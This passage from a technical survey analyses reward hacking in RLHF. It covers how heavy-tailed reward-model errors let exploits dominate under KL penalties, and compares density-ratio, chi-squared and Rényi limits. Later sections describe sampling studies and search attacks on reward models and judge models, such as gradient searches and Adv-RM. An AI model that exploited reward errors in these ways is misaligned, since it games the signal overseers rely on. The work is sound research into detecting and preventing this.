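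Suppose the outputs of some bad policy make up less than a fraction ε of the data. A reward model can give all of them the top score and score everything else exactly right. If no error exceeds 1, the model's average error is below ε, yet the bad policy is optimal under that model.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when developers regularize the policy, as they do in RLHF. Suppose the KL penalty has β = 0.1, and the reward model over-scores the class in the example by 1 point and gives every other output zero. The average error is then only 0.0001, but the optimal policy produces exploits 69% of the time. To meet the takeover condition, an exploit with surprisal L needs a premium just above βL, which adds only about βL × e^(−L) to the average error. At 20 nats and β = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

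A guarantee is still possible if the average error is small compared with the probability of the rarest output. If the data distribution gives every output a probability of at least p, no single error can exceed the average error divided by p. This requirement is unrealistic for language. If each token in a 24-token passage has a probability of one in ten, the passage has a probability of 10⁻²⁴, so guaranteeing an error of at most 1 point on it would require an average error of at most 10⁻²⁴.

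A cleverer algorithm does not remove the problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any method that samples from the base policy and looks up scores and probabilities. They measure the reward model by its mean squared error ε² under the base policy. They also define the coverage coefficient C of a good policy as the average density ratio over that policy's outputs, so a high C means that the base policy rarely produces what the good policy produces. For any algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, they prove that some true reward and some reward model with this error leave the algorithm short of a policy with coverage coefficient at most C by at least

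¼ × √(C × ε²)

With a root-mean-square error of 0.05 and C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.125 on a scale with a maximum of at least 1. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee based on average error alone. It is not specifically about exploits, because the shortfall can come from missing good outputs as well as from choosing bad ones.

### Capping the density ratio

The most direct remedy is to limit how much more often the policy can produce any output than the base policy does. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design of this kind called the quantilizer. It ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, for example the actions a human would be likely to take (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

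Since a quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the base distribution and rescales it to total 1, no output becomes more than 1/q times as probable. For any cost that is never negative, the average cost therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q:

Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(y) c(y)

With q = 0.5, the density ratio is at most 2. The policy in the example can then produce exploits at most twice in 10,000 outputs, so its mean error is at most 0.2. The bound holds however heavy the tail is, as long as the mean is finite.

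Any policy with this guarantee must obey the cap. If a policy made some output more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution, a cost that fell on that output alone would break the guarantee. Among policies that obey the cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected score because it raises the probability of the highest-scoring outputs as far as the cap allows.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score, has a similar cap. An output can be selected only if it is among the n draws, so its density ratio is at most n. Best-of-100 produces an exploit about 1% of the time, so its mean error is about 10. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most ln 100 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats, but an arbitrary policy with that KL divergence could produce exploits 47% of the time. The cap loosens as n grows. When Huang,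 Block and colleagues used best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as n increased.

A cap on the density ratio protects against reward errors only to the extent that they are rare under the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget some possible failures when writing a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes that the teacher makes often. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and also in repeated games. Text generation can be seen as a repeated game with one move per token, so the cap has to apply to the whole response. A cap of 2 on each token of a 24-token passage allows a density ratio of up to about 17 million for the passage, and a ratio of 10,000 is enough to make a one-in-10,000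 exploit certain.

### Limiting chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence limits the density ratio on average instead of for every output:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y) × (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²

This equals the average density ratio over the trained policy's outputs, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a very large ratio increases it far less.

If μ is the mean error under the base policy, the change in mean error can be written as

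Σ π₀(y) × (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1) × (X(y) − μ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(χ² × variance of X under the base policy). In the example, a χ² budget of 0.05 allows the mean error to rise by √(0.05 × 100), or 2.24, to about 2.3. A policy reaches this limit by producing exploits 0.23% of the time, 23 times as often as the base policy.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a version of this bound for differences in reward between two responses, since differences are all that preference data can determine. They argue that chi-squared is the right quantity to penalize because it measures how far a reward model's accuracy under the base policy carries over to another policy, which KL divergence does not. (Their chi-squared is half the one used here, so their budget of 0.05 would be 0.1 on this scale.)

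The bound requires the error to have finite variance, and some heavy-tailed errors don't. If the probability that the error exceeds t falls as 1/t², the variance is infinite and no limit on the chi-squared divergence bounds the mean error, though a cap on the density ratio still does.

### What KL needs

A KL bound needs more than a finite variance. The inequality from the previous section, applied to the error, is

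mean of X under π ≤ (KL(π‖π₀) + ln E₀[e^(λX)]) / λ

for any λ > 0, where E₀ is the average under the base policy. The quantity E₀[e^(λX)] is called an exponential moment, and it must be finite for some λ. Where it is, the shape of the tail determines how fast reward can grow. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if rewards under the base policy are sub-Gaussian, the possible improvement grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence, whatever the algorithm. For sub-exponential rewards, the upper limit is linear in the divergence.

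In the example, every exponential moment is finite because no error exceeds 1,000. For a budget of 0.05, the bound is tightest when λ is about 0.00487. The logarithm of the exponential moment is then 0.0129, so the bound is (0.05 + 0.0129)/0.00487, or about 12.9. A policy that produces exploits 1.29% of the time reaches this bound.

The difference from chi-squared grows as exploits get rarer and larger. In each row of the table, the error has a standard deviation of 10 under the base policy. The last three columns give the highest mean error each limit allows.

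| Base probability | Error | Density ratio ≤ 2 | χ² ≤ 0.05 | KL ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁴ | 1,000 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| 1 in 10⁸ | 100,000 | 0.002 | 2.2 | about 420 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 10 million | 0.00002 | 2.2 | about 24,000 |

The KL column increases because the penalty for producing an exploit grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while its error in these rows grows with the square root of its rarity. Kwa and colleagues' theorems on heavy tails describe the limit of this process, where no KL budget bounds the mean error. A developer who knew only the error's variance could calculate a chi-squared bound but not a KL bound.

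### Rényi divergence

Rényi divergence connects these limits through a parameter α, called its order:

D_α(π‖π₀) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ π₀(y) × (π(y)/π₀(y))^α

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. It never decreases as α rises, so the same budget is stricter at a higher order. In the example, a budget of 0.05 allows a mean error of 12.9 at order 1, about 2.4 at order 2 and 0.105 at infinite order.

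Zhang and colleagues propose limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL in RLHF, and they test such penalties in training experiments. Their Theorem 5.2 bounds the increase in average proxy reward:

E_π[U] − E₀[U] ≤ C × (2^(1/θ) × [D_α(π‖π₀) + K]^(1/θ) + 2)

Here θ is the tail parameter from the first section, which is below 1 for heavy tails. C is a scale for which the base policy's average of e^((|U − mean|/C)^θ) is at most 2. K is a constant that depends on α and θ.

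For a fixed divergence budget, the bound is finite even when θ is below 1, so the proxy reward cannot rise without limit as it can under a KL budget. The bound grows faster when the tail is heavier, as the square of the divergence at θ = 1/2 and as the cube at θ = 1/3.

The theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee. If the exploit accounts for all the variation in reward and θ is 1/2, then C is about 12. At order 2 and a budget of 0.05, the bound exceeds 110, while the direct calculation gives 2.4. Because of its added constants, the bound stays above 100 even at zero divergence, where the policy is the base policy and the increase is zero. The theorem also bounds only the proxy reward, so a policy can satisfy it while its true utility falls.

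It also doesn't cover every heavy tail. A power law shrinks more slowly than e^(−(t/C)^θ) for every positive θ, so errors from a repetition loop with a power-law tail don't fit any value of θ. For such tails, Hölder's inequality bounds the mean error under a Rényi budget of order α whenever the average of |X|^(α/(α−1)) is finite under the base policy. For the power law in the first section, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, any order above 1.5 is enough.

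Zhang and colleagues also derive the policy that maximizes reward under a Rényi budget. It gives zero probability to outputs that score below a threshold. Above the threshold, it multiplies an output's base probability by a power of the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. At order 2, that power is 1. The KL-optimal policy instead multiplies by an exponential of the score, so one extreme score can dominate the policy.

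### Equal numbers are not equally strict

A chi-squared budget of 0.05 and a KL budget of 0.05 are different restrictions, and a density-ratio cap of 2 is on another scale, so it is fairer to compare the limits by how much legitimate improvement each one permits. Suppose that, apart from the exploit, true utility is normally distributed under the base policy with standard deviation 1. The table gives the largest gain in utility under each limit if the policy ignores the exploit, and the largest mean error if it pursues only the exploit.

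| Limit | Largest gain in utility | Largest mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio ≤ 2 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| χ² ≤ 0.05 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| Rényi of order 2 ≤ 0.05 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| KL ≤ 0.05 | 0.32 | 12.9 |

Of the four limits, the cap of 2 allows the most ordinary improvement and restricts the exploit the most. A policy that keeps only the better half of the base policy's outputs satisfies the cap, but its KL divergence of 0.69 nats and chi-squared divergence of 1 are far over both budgets of 0.05.

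A density-ratio cap of about 1.13 and a KL budget of 0.025 would permit the same gain of 0.22 as the chi-squared budget. The largest mean errors would then be 0.11 for the cap, 2.3 for chi-squared and 7.5 for KL. KL would still protect least against this exploit, but about half of its apparent disadvantage relative to chi-squared came from the choice of numbers.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the limit for each prompt. It samples several candidate responses, estimates the tail of their scores, and moves from KL-like toward chi-squared-like selection when the tail looks heavy. However, the analysis assumes scores between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 outputs is nearly the opposite case. About 99% of samples of 100 candidates would not contain it, so the estimate would usually not reflect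 it.

### When the policy moves far from the base

All of these bounds weight errors by the base policy's probabilities, so one objection is that they become too loose to be useful when they are needed. For example, a policy that always writes the same 24-token passage, with a surprisal of 55 nats under the base policy, has a chi-squared divergence from the base policy of about 10²⁴. The bound then allows the mean error to change by about 10¹² standard deviations.

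Even much smaller changes to the policy let the bound allow a large change in mean error. In an earlier example, a policy gained 2 points on normally distributed scores at a KL divergence of 2 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is e⁴ − 1, or about 54, so the bound allows the mean error to change by 7.3 standard deviations, which is 73 points if the standard deviation of the error is 10. Because Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, any policy 10 nats from the base policy has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000.

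Work on coverage keeps the policy where the reward model's measured accuracy still applies, and guarantees only that the result will compete with other policies that the data cover well. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove such a guarantee for χPO, a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, but its objective comes from the same KL-penalized problem. χPO adds a chi-squared penalty, which, for scores between 0 and R, reduces the highest density ratio under the optimal policy from as much as e^(R/β) to roughly 1 + R/β.

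Their example with four responses shows what this achieves. The base policy gives a safe response worth 0.5 half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n), and the remaining response is worth 0. About 13% of the time, a dataset of n comparisons contains neither rare response, so the fitted reward may favor the wrong one. If it does and n = 1,000, the optimal KL-penalized policy gives the rare worthless response at least as often as the safe one when β is below about 0.072. χPO limits the probability of that worthless response to about 1/(βn), or 1.4% at β = 0.072.

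χPO's penalty still has to be large relative to the scores. At β = 0.1, if the exploit scores one point too high, the penalty limits it to 0.09% of outputs, compared with 69% under KL alone. If the exploit scores 1,000 points too high, it makes up more than 99% of outputs even with the penalty. Unlike a fixed coefficient, a fixed chi-squared budget would still limit it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different assumption. They call a reward function a reasonable proxy if it correlates with true reward on the base policy's behavior, and they say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing it leaves true reward below the base policy's. If the correlation is r, they prove that

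ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × (ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where ΔV and ΔU are the changes in average true and proxy reward, and σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations under the base policy. If the proxy gain is large enough to make the right-hand side positive, true reward must have risen.

For the running example, suppose that true utility has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the exploit. Although the reward model scores 9,999 in 10,000 outputs perfectly, its correlation with true utility is only 0.1. With a chi-squared budget of 0.05, the theorem guarantees an improvement once the proxy has gained more than 2.236 points. But no policy within that budget can gain more than 2.247, so the theorem can guarantee an improvement of at most 0.011. The guarantee against reward hacking holds, but it leaves almost no room for useful training in this example. A developer whose sample contained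 no exploit would measure a correlation of 1 and conclude that no penalty was necessary.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings, including RLHF, where a larger reward model provided the true reward. In the RLHF setting, the base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, training scored 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. This difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for using a penalty than for replacing KL with chi-squared.

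A penalty's effect can depend more on what it compares than on its formula. RLHF penalties usually compare the actions that two policies take in the same situation, but small differences in action can lead to very different situations over time. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared penalties on actions never beat the base policy, which scored −72,600. Penalizing differences in the occupancy measure, the overall distribution of situations and actions, raised the score to −47,600. The two comparisons are equivalent for a single chatbot response but not for agents that take many steps. Kwa and colleagues reply that their result about heavy tails also applies to KL on occupancy measures.

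Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically refits it on the original training responses, giving more weight to those the current policy is more likely to produce. This outperformed baseline methods in summarization and chatbot training. Reweighting can correct an exploit that is in the data but was too rare to influence the first fit. If the exploit is not in the data, reweighting cannot help, and only new labels on the policy's current outputs can reveal the error.

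## Sampling studies: rewards of ordinary, random and exhaustively listed outputs

The simplest way to look for a heavy tail is to draw many outputs, score them and examine the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues did this in 2024 as the first direct test of their own theory. They used Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, two reward models that had done reasonably well on the public benchmark RewardBench.

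Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens, which approximate a draw from all possible strings. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 2 7B-chat generated, each continuing from five random tokens. These texts approximate a draw from a base policy.

### Reading a tail from a sample

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores in three ways. A normal probability plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a normal sample of the same size. Normally distributed scores form a straight line, and a heavier upper tail makes the curve bend upward at the right. An exponential probability plot makes the same comparison with an exponential distribution. The curve bends downward if the tail is lighter than exponential and keeps getting steeper if the tail is heavy.

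The Hill estimator takes the k highest scores and averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the next score down:

κ̂ = (1/k) × Σ ln(r₍ᵢ₎ / r₍ₖ₊₁₎)

If the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t^a, the estimate stays near 1/a over a range of k. With a lighter tail, the estimate keeps falling as k shrinks. For a normal distribution centered on zero, it is about 0.21 for the top 5% of values, 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%.

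On the Llama texts, all three methods suggested a light tail. The scores looked roughly normal, the exponential plot bent downward, and the Hill estimate never stabilized. Pythia's scores for random tokens also looked normal.

Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the exponential plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated over the rest. Kwa and colleagues considered this consistent with a light tail, but by the criterion they applied to the Llama texts, an estimate that stabilizes indicates a heavy tail. A value of 0.20 would mean that the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t⁵, which is heavy enough for their theorem.

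The Hill estimate is weak evidence for either reading because it depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model. If scores above 2 follow the 1/t⁵ law exactly, the estimate is 0.20. Adding 2 to every score lowers the estimate to 0.11 without changing any comparison between responses.

A heavy tail over random tokens would matter little anyway, because the KL penalty for producing random tokens is so large. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts for the similar reason that Llama is a more reasonable base policy than a random token generator. Still, a text that continues from five random tokens is only a rough substitute for a chatbot's answer to a user. If Llama fell into repetition loops as often as GPT-2 Large did in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, the sample would contain about 35 loops, but the length limit would keep each loop to at most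 133 tokens.

### Tails differ between prompts

Pooling scores from many prompts can create a misleading tail. Reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so training doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. If a few prompts have high scores for every response, the pooled sample has a long upper tail that a policy can't exploit, because it can't choose its prompts.

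Hsu and colleagues measured tails separately for each prompt as part of Best-of-Tails, their selection method. They took 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of everyday instructions, with 1,024 responses to each. They rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and described the tail by how quickly responses thin out near the maximum:

P(1 − score ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

The proportion of responses that score within 0.1 of the maximum is one in 10 billion at κ = 0.1, one in ten at κ = 1, and about 79% at κ = 10. The estimate of κ comes from applying the Hill formula to 1/(1 − score).

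The estimates ranged from what they call light tails (small κ) to heavy ones (large κ). With 1,024 responses, their method uses the top 32 scores, which gives each estimate a standard error of about 18% of its value. Noise therefore explains some of the variation between prompts, but probably not the full range.

However, a prompt on which most responses score nearly 1 has a very large κ and no rare extremes. The estimate also depends on the maximum used for rescaling, and a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural maximum. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate can be misleading when the distribution has several peaks, and a cluster of high-scoring exploits would create an extra peak. Their measurements show that tail shape varies between prompts, but not whether any prompt has the kind of tail that Kwa and colleagues were looking for.

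### Every possible one-token response

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided sampling by restricting responses to a single token. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 responses, and each model built on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000. These scores are the closest thing to a measured distribution of rewards over all inputs. Nine of the ten models ranked in RewardBench's top 20.

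All ten distributions had a longer upper tail than lower tail. In a 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama, "freedom" scored highest at 3.36, which is 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. In a 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma, "LOVE" scored highest at 4.56, or 7.0 standard deviations above the mean. The means and standard deviations cover only the tokens that both vocabularies share. The highest of this many draws would usually be about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution, and 11 or 12 for an exponential distribution. The two models' scores therefore have a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but the highest scores are well within what a light-tailed distribution such as the exponential can produce.

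The highest-scoring tokens also suggest that much of the upper tail is true utility. Few tokens are good answers to the question, and words such as "love", "happiness" and "freedom" are among them, so an accurate scorer would produce a long upper tail here.

Some of the highest scores were clear errors. One 8-billion-parameter model gave its second-highest score to the end-of-text marker, and its top 20 included the code fragments ".Nullable", ".fromLTRB" and "InterruptedException". These tokens ranked alongside "love" and "happiness", so the model scored nonsense like a good answer, but not far above every good answer.

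Many of the most troubling errors were among the lowest scores. Several models gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, alongside slurs and malformed code. Because these errors are negative, optimization pushes the policy away from these words. The errors can do harm, but they do not create the upper tail that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had ranked things, people and concepts in pairs. Reward model rankings of about 7,500 items agreed only moderately with the human ranking, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.29. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Rankings cannot show how large an error is in points, and the website's users are not a representative group.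 But the comparison shows that even a reward model that does well on benchmarks can put a poor choice at the top of a long list.

The ten models scored outputs on very different scales, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for one model and less than 0.04 for another. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, the penalty for one nat of divergence is about 0.03 standard deviations of reward under the first model and more than 2.5 under the second. A premium in points therefore means little without knowing the reward model's scale and the KL coefficient the developer uses with it.

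A list that counts every token once also ignores how likely a policy is to produce each one. Christian, Thompson and colleagues ran into this problem in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), when they treated the difference between two language models' log-probabilities as a reward. The most extreme values often belonged to "junk" tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they multiplied each difference by the token's average probability under the two models. On the same question, "Freedom" then ranked first and "Love" near the bottom, which matched the difference they had found between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models.

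The 2025 study also found that reward models tend to give common words higher scores. For the "greatest thing" question, the effect was significant in eight of the ten models, and in five after controlling for whether a word is positive or negative. This bias is much smaller than a 6-standard-deviation outlier, but common words usually have low surprisal, so a policy can exploit it with little KL penalty.

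One-token responses cannot contain a repetition loop, a false argument or a faked test result, and exhaustive listing is impractical for longer responses. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token responses, which would take half a year to score at a thousand per second. Three-token responses would take over 60,000 years at the same rate.

### From reward to error

Apart from the comparison with human rankings, these studies measure the reward U, whereas the question is about the error X = U − V. An error can exceed t only if the reward exceeds t/2 or the true utility is below −t/2, so

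P(X > t) ≤ P(U > t/2) + P(V < −t/2)

A light upper tail in the reward therefore implies a light upper tail in the error, provided that true utility has a light lower tail. Utility meets this condition if it has a lower bound, as when every answer is either right or wrong. The condition is unnecessary if error and utility are independent.

A plot of reward model scores can fail to reveal heavy-tailed error if some outputs are disastrous but receive ordinary scores. Suppose a coding assistant occasionally deletes a user's files, which has a true utility of −1,000, and the reward model gives the response a score of 1. The error is 1,001, but the score does not stand out in the plot. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that heavy tails in error and utility could cancel in this way, but they consider it unusual. It seems more plausible for agents that can do lasting damage than for a chatbot. Even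 then, optimizing for the score does not particularly favor these outputs over others with the same score.

Researchers can measure error more directly on tasks with checkable answers, because all wrong answers have the same true utility and differences between their scores are therefore differences in error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, suggest plotting −ln of the fraction of wrong answers that score above t against t. As t increases, the slope keeps rising if the error is normal, levels off if it is exponential and falls toward zero if it is heavy-tailed.

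They also prove what each case means for best-of-n sampling, assuming that true utility is bounded and independent of the error. The two extremes resemble Thomas and Kwa's results on selection. As n grows, utility approaches its maximum with normal errors and returns to the average with heavy-tailed ones. With exponential-tailed errors, utility levels off between the two. For example, if half of all answers are correct, correct answers score 1 point higher on average, and the error has a two-sided exponential distribution with scale 1, accuracy levels off at 73%.

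For real data, Gui and colleagues used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four language models, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction following. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model for a drop in accuracy at high n. Such drops were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a second experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, and none showed a statistically supported drop when given both the question and the answer.

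One model did fail when it saw only the answers. Its accuracy on the harder benchmark peaked at best-of-4 and was 6 percentage points lower at best-of-256. The drop largely disappeared when the researchers kept the question's place in the input but masked its content. Masking gave the model no more information about the question, which suggests that the unfamiliar input format caused the failure.

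Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, often saw true reward fall as n rose to 1,024. They drew many more responses per prompt, which could explain the disagreement, since a pool of 32 cannot show a problem that appears only at best-of-500. Another possible explanation is that several of their language models and reward models were small, with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

A light tail does not guarantee safety either, because errors can be larger on wrong answers than on right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers vary more,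 accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. If the larger standard deviation is 1.2, n* is about 270,000, which is too large for any ordinary experiment to reveal the problem.

The same thing can happen under a KL penalty. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, if half of the base policy's answers are correct, the optimal policy gives mostly incorrect answers at any β below about 0.345. Every distribution in this example is normal, so a plot of the rewards would look light-tailed, which could be falsely reassuring.

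### What a sample can rule out

Suppose 16,000 independent draws contain no exploit. If the true probability of an exploit is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^16,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/16,000. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 1 in 5,300, a surprisal of 8.6 nats. In general, the limit after n draws with no occurrences is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

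The table shows how many exploit-free draws would rule out each rarer class and the premium at which that class would take over according to the rough condition M > βL.

| Base probability of the class | Surprisal (nats) | Draws needed | Premium needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,300 | 8.6 | 16,000 | 0.86 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 3 million | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 20.7 | 3 billion | 2.1 |
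| 1 in 1 trillion | 27.6 | 3 trillion | 2.8 |

Each row after the second requires a thousand times as many draws as the row before it, but the premium an exploit needs to take over rises by only 0.7 points. Sampling therefore soon becomes impractical, while the required premium is still modest. The calculation also assumes that someone would recognize an exploit in the sample. Kwa and colleagues plotted scores, so an exploit that scored no higher than a good answer would not stand out.

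Samples are much more informative about best-of-n selection. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models behave identically except on the top fraction δ of scores, the average true utility they achieve under best-of-n can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n, as a share of the full range of utility. For δ = 1/5,300, this is 0.3% at n = 16, 17% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 5,300. A developer who has examined 16,000 outputs for a prompt can therefore be fairly confident about best-of-16 on that prompt. Best-of-16 can increase an output's probability by at most a factor of 16, whereas a policy trained with a small KL coefficient can increase it by far more.

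Fitting a curve to the sample and extending it does not solve the problem. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, errors from a Student t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is formally heavy-tailed, gave rising accuracy at n = 512, as normal errors did. Extrapolation also assumes that rarer outputs are more extreme versions of the common ones. An exploit may be a different kind of text, in which case the reward model's scores for ordinary answers can't be used to predict its score for the exploit.

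## Search studies: inputs found by attacking reward models

Researchers can search for a reward model's worst errors instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample. A search starts from some text, tries changes and keeps those that raise the score, so it can reach inputs that would not appear in a trillion random draws. But it doesn't estimate how often the base policy would produce these inputs. A sample without exploits puts an upper limit on their probability, whereas an exploit found by search could be anywhere from slightly to extremely improbable. Researchers have to measure its probability separately, and most have not.

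### Gradient search on Starling

Kwa and colleagues added a search to their sampling study because sampling reaches the extreme tail slowly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding prompt suffixes that get around a chatbot's safety training. It starts from a string of tokens and uses the gradient of the reward model's score to estimate roughly how much each possible token substitution would raise that score. It then scores some of the most promising substitutions exactly, keeps the best and repeats. They ran 1,000 iterations on 133-token inputs to Starling 7B-alpha.

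The best string scored 2.2377, while the outputs of Llama 2 7B-chat averaged 0.3329. This 1.90-point difference is small for a search that could use any tokens. If Llama's scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest of the 16,000 sampled texts should score about 4 standard deviations above the average. The string would score higher than that text only if the standard deviation were below about 0.48 points.

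According to the theory of rare inputs, using the string for 1% of outputs would add only about 0.019 points to the average reward. At the same KL divergence, a policy could instead always choose from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the base policy's outputs. If scores are normally distributed, all of those outputs lie more than 4.6 standard deviations above the average. Even if one standard deviation were only 0.1 points, choosing from them would add about 0.49 points, 25 times as much as using the string.

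This is good evidence against one string but weaker evidence about Starling. Kwa and colleagues say that more powerful optimization methods could provide better evidence. They also say these methods might find heavy-tailed rewards in open reward models, which could help explain why other researchers saw true utility fall under optimization.

The search on Starling maximized reward alone, so it did not favor text that Llama might write, and it ended at a surprisal of about 10 nats per token. A stronger search for reward alone would have the same limitation. A search that maximized reward minus β times surprisal would test the takeover condition directly. At ordinary values of β, it might well return fluent text.

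Other gradient searches have the same limitation. Christian and colleagues extended their 2025 study of one-word answers by searching for longer responses with very high or very low scores. Many of the best results were ungrammatical. They think this probably distinguishes the reward model from a language model trained on it. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes attacks on process reward models, which score the reasoning in a solution. The attacks searched for additions that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. In one version, the additions were arbitrary vectors in the space where the model represents tokens. A language model can only write tokens, so no policy can produce such an input. A second version forced the vectors to correspond to real tokens.

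*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a study of attacks on judge models, states that gradient methods may find tokens unlike anything a model would naturally write, while sequences sampled from a model's own predictions are more realistic examples of what training could exploit.

### Searching for disagreement between reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for reward model errors with a language model instead of a gradient. Their method, Adv-RM, trains the language model with reinforcement learning to write responses that score well on a target reward model and badly on a second one. They use disagreement between the two in place of human judgment, on the assumption that two reward models rarely make the same mistake.

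The attacking policy starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If a response scores above the base policy's average on the target model, its reward is the target's score minus λ times the second model's score. Otherwise, the reward is much lower. Both scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. At λ = 10, lowering the second model's score by one standard deviation increases the reward ten times as much as raising the target's score by the same amount.

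This weighting affects what the search can show about tails, because a response can qualify with only a slightly above-average score on the target model if the second model rates it as terrible. For example, a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true utility of −3 give an error of 3.5 standard deviations. Such large errors are real, but they come mostly from low utility. An optimizer that uses only the target's score would not favor these responses over good ones with the same score.

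Bukharin and colleagues first tested Adv-RM in a synthetic setting, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the "true" scores and labeled the training data for a smaller one. Under their strict test, an attack succeeded if the response scored above average on the small model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the large one. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Ordinary training of a policy on the small model's scores, run for three times the optimal duration, succeeded on 1.3% of them, and replacing words with synonyms succeeded on none.

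They then attacked three large public reward models. Here an attack succeeded if the target model ranked the adversarial response above an ordinary one but a judge ranked the ordinary one higher.

| Target reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
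| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

With human judges, the two comparison methods succeeded between 13% and 24% of the time. Each human-judged figure comes from about 50 comparisons, so it is uncertain by several percentage points, but the gap is far larger. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the Llama judge recognized far fewer of the bad responses than people did. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses can fool judge models too.

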